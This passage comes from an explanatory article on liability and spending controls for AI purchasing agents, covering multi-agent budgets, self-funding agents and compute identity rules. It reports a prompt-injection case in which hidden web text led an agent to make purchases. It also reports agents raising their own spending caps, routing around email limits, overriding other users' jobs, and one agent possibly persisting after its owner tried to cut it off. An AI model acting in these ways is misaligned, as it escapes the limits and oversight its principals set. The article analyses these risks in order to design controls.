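If the agent ordered 4,000 copies of the same $4 port table, both conditions would probably hold, because a buyer has no use for a second copy of a data file. If it bought one file on the wrong port, the seller would have no reason to suspect a mistake. The article also covers third-party interference, which could include a planted web page, but again only if the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong.

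The Model Law leaves the user's claims against the company that provided the system to other law. US law leaves much the same gap.

### Who should bear the loss?

The argument for making users bear the loss is that they chose the agent, set its limits and benefit from its work. If they could return whatever their agent bought, they would have little reason to set sensible limits. Goodwin also warns of buyer's remorse, where a customer who dislikes a purchase claims that it didn't arrive as agreed. But users can't inspect the model or prevent every attack on it.

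An agent's developer can make the agent safer for every customer at once, and liability would give the developer a financial reason to do so. A New York enforcement attorney argued in November that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also called for AI creators to be liable for what they build. But a developer that earns a few cents from a task may not know that the customer has connected the agent to a large account. The forecasting firm built its own agent from another company's model, so it would have to show that the fault lay in the model and not in its own code.

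Sellers write the terms, control the refund policy and can ask for confirmation of an unusual order. They already bear many card losses in practice. But they usually can't see what the buyer told the agent. Goodwin also notes that large sellers can pass the risk to an agent platform, while small ones lack the bargaining power to do so.

Payment companies can stop a suspicious payment and spread losses over millions of customers, which is the reasoning behind refund schemes in Europe. But a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer allowed. The Bank Policy Institute, a US lobby group, argues that agents are too vulnerable to prompt injection to have any access to accounts. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, since agents could move customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest. This could cost banks $47 billion a year, according to one estimate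 in National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

For now, most contracts favour whoever wrote them. Wells Fargo's terms, in force since November 24, treat every transaction by a customer's agent as authorized. JPMorgan Chase will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own from January 2027, although it says it won't let outside agents act inside accounts. Consumers still have some protection, because US law doesn't let them waive their Regulation E rights by contract. AI companies' own terms may not fully protect the companies, since customers could bring product liability claims (Hill (2026), in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*).

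One exception is American Express, which has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, according to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, enforce the user's limits and keep records. Goodwin points out that following such rules protects a company from network fines, but not from its customers' claims.

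A sensible rule would put the loss on whoever failed to make a check they were responsible for. If the firm sets a limit of $15 and the credential provider approves $300, the provider should pay, because it could see the limit. This would give companies a reason to check properly and users a reason to write limits that others can check. The rule wouldn't cover a bad purchase that passes every check. The user would naturally bear that loss, unless the agent was defective or someone committed fraud.

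### Three purchases that went wrong

The agent stayed within its limits but bought Tidewater's $12 non-commercial licence when the firm needed the $90 commercial one. Tidewater delivered what it offered and couldn't have known the firm's plans. The contract is valid, the payment was authorized, and Article 8 wouldn't help. The firm loses $12 unless Tidewater agrees to put it towards the right licence. Harbor Data, however, broke its contract by leaving December out of the $60 file. The 31 missing rows are 8.5% of the file, or about $5 of the price, but the firm could reasonably ask for more if its forecast needed the full year.

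**A purchase beyond the limits.** Suppose the credential provider misreads the limit of 1500 cents as $1,500 and approves a $300 file from Freight Index. Freight Index saw a valid mandate that named it as an approved merchant, but it did not see the $15 limit, so it has a good argument that the agent had apparent authority. If that argument succeeds, the firm owes Freight Index the $300. The firm has a better claim against the provider, because AP2 requires the provider to test the payment against every limit. The signed mandate shows what the limit was, but AP2 leaves others to resolve disputes, so the firm needs a contract that makes the provider pay for failed checks. If the provider's terms exclude such losses, the firm may well have to bear the $300 itself.

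**A manipulated web page.** On that Monday in May, hidden text on a page told the agent to buy five $15 files from Crop Monitor. The purchases were within every limit, so the bank will probably treat all $75 as authorized. The outcome depends on who planted the text. If Crop Monitor did, the firm can cancel the contracts for fraud, dispute the card charges and, in a country that has adopted Article 8, argue that the seller knew the orders were unexpected. If a stranger did, Crop Monitor is an innocent seller that delivered what the agent ordered. The firm can ask for a refund or sue the stranger, if it can find them, but neither is likely to be worth an employee's time for $75. A copy of the web page belongs in the record at step 5 because the seller can change the page within minutes, and without a copy the firm may be unable to show that anyone manipulated its agent.

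## Many agents, and agents that earn their own money

The hidden text in May cost the forecasting firm $75, too little to be worth pursuing. If agents at 200 firms had read the same page under the same limits, the firms would have lost $15,000 in total, but each would have seen only its own $75 loss. A cap on one agent doesn't limit what a group of agents spends. A principal who controls an agent through its allowance also loses that control once the agent earns its own money.

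### What many small budgets can buy

A firm can use a shared ledger to hold its own agents to one total budget, as it does for sub-agents. When the agents belong to different principals, or to one person with many accounts, usually nobody keeps a shared ledger.

Suppose an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rents for $2.50 an hour. The firm's monthly $1,200 then pays for one chip for 480 hours. Thirty-eight agents with the same budget could pool their money and rent 750 chips for a day for $45,000 (750 × 24 × $2.50). A new US export rule starts to restrict data centres that serve Chinese companies at about that capacity, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). No agent would have exceeded its budget, and if the agents spread the order over several providers, each with its own limits, no provider would see the whole purchase.

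An aggregate limit caps the total spending of a group of agents. Whoever enforces it must know which accounts belong together, keep a single running total for them and be able to refuse any purchase that would exceed the limit. A cloud provider can do this only for its own customers, and it may not know that two accounts have the same owner.

### The same mistake many times over

Suppose 100 agents each have a 2% chance of wasting $15 on a useless file. The expected loss is $30, whether or not their mistakes are related. The spread around that figure depends heavily on ρ, the correlation between any two agents' mistakes. For n agents that each waste w dollars with probability p, the standard deviation is

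w × √(n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

This comes to $21 if the agents' mistakes are unrelated (ρ = 0), $69 if ρ = 0.1, and $210 if ρ = 1. When ρ = 1, there is a 98% chance that nothing goes wrong and a 2% chance that all 100 agents buy the same useless file and lose $1,500 in total.

Agents built on the same model can behave much as in the last case. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 GPT agents a choice of roads. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the alternative nearly empty. The average trip rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, because people increasingly took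 the road the agents avoided.

Agents that buy compute could easily do the same after a warning about one provider, and all switch to another, which then runs out of machines. Mixing models may help only partly, since two other model families in the experiment shifted in the same direction, though without all settling on one road. A simpler precaution is to have ordinary code choose at random among offers within, say, 5% of the lowest price.

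### Several agents on one budget

A shared cap limits total spending, but the agents still have to decide who gets the money. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested agents that each served a different user. In one of their four settings, between four and 16 researchers had agents run overnight jobs from a shared budget of language-model tokens. The budget never covered every job. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. The agents could start jobs and shrink or stop other people's. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result.

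| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving every user | 64% | 32% |
| An agent for each user, able to exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| An agent for each user, unable to exchange messages | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams did worse partly because they spent tokens on jobs they never finished and partly because many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. GPT and Qwen agents also took resources from other users by stopping or shrinking their jobs without agreement, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a principal who looked only at the total would favour the agents that overrode other people.

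Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users beat the single agent. The researchers also reran cases that Opus 5 teams had failed in another setting, where agents shared food orders and bookings. Teams succeeded in 73% of these cases when checkout was blocked until the paying agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without this change.

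The scenarios were designed to create conflict, and the single agent could read every user's request, which competing companies would be unlikely to allow. The forecasting firm could allow it, though. If it runs agents for several clients on one compute budget, one lead should rank the jobs, and the ledger should release money in that order.

### A cap on spending and a cap on holdings

A spending cap limits how much can be spent from an account over a period, while a holdings cap limits how much the account can hold at any moment. The difference hardly matters for an agent whose only income is a $300 allowance that it can't save up.

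Suppose the firm lets its agent charge customers for each forecast request. The wallet starts with $300, the agent earns $400 a month and spends $300 on data, and the firm adds nothing. The balance grows by $100 a month and reaches $1,500 after a year. If the balance is the only limit, an attacker who takes over the agent can then spend five times what the firm originally put at risk. A $300 monthly spending cap would prevent that, but the firm still couldn't stop the agent by withholding money.

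The usual remedy is a sweep, an automatic transfer of everything above a set level to the principal. How often it runs, and where the earnings arrive, make a large difference. In any period,

spending ≤ opening balance + refills + earnings the agent can reach.

| Arrangement | Held after a year | Most it could spend in the next month | Can it run without the firm's money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit except the balance | $1,500 | $1,900 | Yes |
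| $300 monthly spending cap | $1,500 | $300 | Yes |
| Daily sweep down to $300 | $300 | $700 | Yes |
| Earnings go straight to the firm, which refills the wallet to $300 each month | $300 at most | $300 | No |

The daily sweep keeps the balance below about $313, since the agent earns about $13 a day. But the agent can spend each day's earnings before the sweep runs, so its spending over a month can still reach $300 + $400 = $700. If customers' payments go to an account that the agent can't use, the last term of the formula drops out, and the agent can spend at most what the firm gives it. The firm then has to pay any refunds from that other account, which is a minor drawback.

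A sweep also misses value the agent has moved out of the wallet, such as into gift cards, prepaid cloud credit or a second wallet. A holdings cap should count all of these, and the simplest way to enforce it is to keep sellers of stored value off the payee list. For the brokerage account, the firm can withdraw anything above $500 at each review.

### What self-funding agents earned in 2026

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that can pay for and extend its own operation without human involvement. Several people tried to build something close to one in 2026, mostly with poor results.

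Circle, which sells wallets for agents, made the best-known attempt. Its *Meet Steve* (2026) describes eight agents that bet on the last three matches of the football World Cup through the prediction market Polymarket. Each had its own stablecoin wallet and paid per request for market data and social media sentiment. No agent could raise its own cap, and none exceeded it. One took most of its profit while England and Argentina were level at 1–1, and a few sat out matches where they saw no advantage. The more aggressive ones mostly lost money. Together the eight finished with a little over $10,000, which Circle gave to charity. Circle didn't publish their starting balances, so outsiders can't tell whether they made a profit, and three matches would be too few to show skill anyway.

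A developer in Poland published fuller accounts in a funding request on Manifund, *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*. The agent began in August with 21.50 USDC and an instruction to pay for itself, and after a month it had 22.61. Its server cost about $10 a day. The developer puts the shortfall at roughly 125 times, but $300 of server costs is about 270 times the $1.11 it earned. The agent did competent work, and none of its 50 entries for posted rewards was rejected and two came first, but it never sold anything. The developer also checked 15,155 services listed for x402 payments and found that the median one was making two cents a month.

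An agent called Earendel did much better, earning $880.30 in seven days from 26 sales of prompt collections, according to Indie Hackers' *I gave my AI agent $50*. Its owner used the money to buy it a computer. Most of the income arrived in the last two days, including single payments of $150 and $77, whereas the biggest earlier sale was $20. The owner was publicising the experiment, so some buyers may have paid more to support it than to get the prompts. Within a week, the agent had earned almost 18 times its initial $50 budget, so a principal relying only on that balance to limit its spending would no longer have had a useful cap.

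In Automaton, a project announced in February, an agent starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, has to cover its own costs, and shuts down if the wallet is empty, according to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*. If it makes a profit, it may create a copy of itself and fund the copy's wallet. Pplware gives no earnings figures for the project. If every agent could fund one copy a month, a single agent would become 1,024 after ten months, and a $300 monthly cap on each would allow $307,200 of monthly spending. The first agent's cap would limit the group's total spending only if the copies shared its ledger.

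So far, lack of income has limited these agents more than any control has. That could change quickly as models improve, so their current lack of income is a poor reason to leave out the sweep.

### Would an agent seek money it wasn't told to earn?

These agents all had instructions to make money or predict well. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a sufficiently capable system would try to acquire resources whatever its goal, unless its designers prevented this. Bostrom (2012) developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* as part of the "instrumental convergence" thesis. Money, energy and computing power help with almost any task, so an agent that chooses whatever best serves its goal has a reason to acquire them. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as delivering one accurate forecast, can have this reason, because it can always buy another dataset to make the forecast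 slightly more certain.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, for most possible goals, the best strategy keeps more options open.

The main objection is that an agent's reason to acquire resources may be weak. Earning money takes time and attracts attention, and an agent that needs a $4 table has little to gain from starting a business first. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) used decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires. These agents tended to favour choices that left more choices later, but Gallow found no separate tendency to acquire resources. With money, the two tendencies are hard to separate, because money is useful mainly for keeping choices open. Another objection is that training doesn't pick goals at random, and language models may not pursue any goal as single-mindedly as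 the argument assumes.

The trial by Bottleneck Labs supports that second objection. Its agents were told to make money, but nearly all of them chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one for more than 40 hours in a row. In the same trial, though, two agents that had reached their limits on outgoing email began sending invoices through Stripe, because Stripe would email the recipients for them. Similarly, agents in the Cornell Tech and Yale research raised their own spending caps. This smaller version of the problem, that an agent short of something it needs may look for another way to get it, matters most for someone setting a budget.

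In one report, an agent started earning money without being asked. According to *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*, from the South Korean news site OhmyNews, a developer told several models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. By the developer's account, Gemini 4 Neon checked the bank balance and when its subscription would end, opened a cryptocurrency wallet, started about 40 sub-agents and won around $5 in online contests. The developer then cut off its internet connection and cloud account, and wrote that "none of it worked". OhmyNews takes this to mean that the agent stopped, but it could equally mean that the cuts failed to stop it. The story is weak evidence of what a model would do in an ordinary set-up, because it rests on one person's post and the software was designed to let agents schedule their own work and rewrite their own code.

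### Tests of obtaining money and compute

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests whether AI systems can copy themselves and keep the copies running, not whether they are inclined to. It divides self-replication into separate skills, including obtaining money and computing power, and tests them in controlled settings. With ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions. Models could already rent machines from cloud providers, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably.

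The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gave success rates on such tasks of about 5% for models from 2023 and above 60% for the best models of 2025. The institute still considered the models unlikely to complete the whole sequence undetected in the real world. Current models are considerably stronger, so these scores are best treated as a lower limit on what agents can do now.

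In the real-money trials of 2026, by contrast, agents earned little or nothing. One likely reason is that an agent can pass a step in a test without finding a customer. It can know how to rent a server and still find nobody willing to pay for what it runs there. Agents with access to someone else's money don't need to find customers, so for now the budget and the keys matter more than the agent's business skill.

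### Identifying the customer behind a large purchase

Most proposals for aggregate limits on compute rely on the kind of identity checks that hindered models in *RepliBench*, because a provider can't add up a customer's purchases without knowing which accounts are theirs. Gong notes that regulated finance requires identity screening before anyone can open an account, but that software can control a blockchain wallet without any. A provider that accepts stablecoins may therefore know its customer only by a wallet address.

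In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. Providers would also have had to identify the "beneficial owner" of every account, including American ones, and report on their foreign customers to the government, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

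Export law has changed more. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) reports that since January 2026, exporters of certain AI chips to China have been able to get a case-by-case review instead of a likely refusal, but only if they meet conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access. A broader rule in November targeted companies that rent the chips abroad without importing them. Until then, export controls hadn't covered the service of providing computing power. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the rule reversed part of a position the US government had taken in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014.

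WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains the new rule. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. It applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that share work "as a unified whole". If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes the exporter knows of a violation. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

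This is an aggregate limit that counts many chips together, sometimes across several sites. But it doesn't appear to add up what one customer rents from unconnected data centres, so it works more like a cap on each provider. Its legal basis is also uncertain. Congress has considered but not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the government explicit power over remote access. Still, the rule has been binding since November 19.

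### The case against identity checks

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, asked the Commerce Department to withdraw its 2024 proposal. The coalition argued that a provider would have to check every customer to find out which ones are foreign. The department had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, but the coalition pointed to a survey of banks in which a customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500.

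The bank figures are probably far too high for a cloud account, but even the lower estimate matters to small buyers. A $39 check would add 0.3% to the forecasting firm's compute spending of up to $14,400 a year, but it equals almost four months' bills for a hobbyist who pays $10 a month. A provider could reasonably decide to turn such customers away. Large providers can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over many more accounts, so checks may push business towards them. Those providers would then have detailed records of who buys compute and how much, and some of them develop AI models that compete with their customers' models.

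The coalition also doubted that the checks would work. It cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that they were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. The committee consists of industry executives, so it isn't neutral, but the $14,000 Bedrock bill shows how the checks can fail. The attackers used a real customer's keys, so AWS could not have stopped them by verifying the customer's identity.

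Checking only large purchases would spare most small buyers. At $2.50 an hour, 750 H100s cost about $1.4 million a month, far more than the forecasting firm will spend. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may need to ask about their customers' customers, so a small firm that rents through an overseas reseller could still have to disclose its owners.

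A high threshold also wouldn't catch the 38 agents that pool their budgets. To catch them by identity, providers would have to check buyers who spend $1,200 a month and compare records with each other, which is what the coalition fears. A provider could instead look at how the machines are connected. Training a large model usually requires many chips with very fast connections between them, and a provider can see and limit such a cluster without knowing who each small customer is. That wouldn't help with a thousand separate agents, which can run on scattered machines without fast connections.
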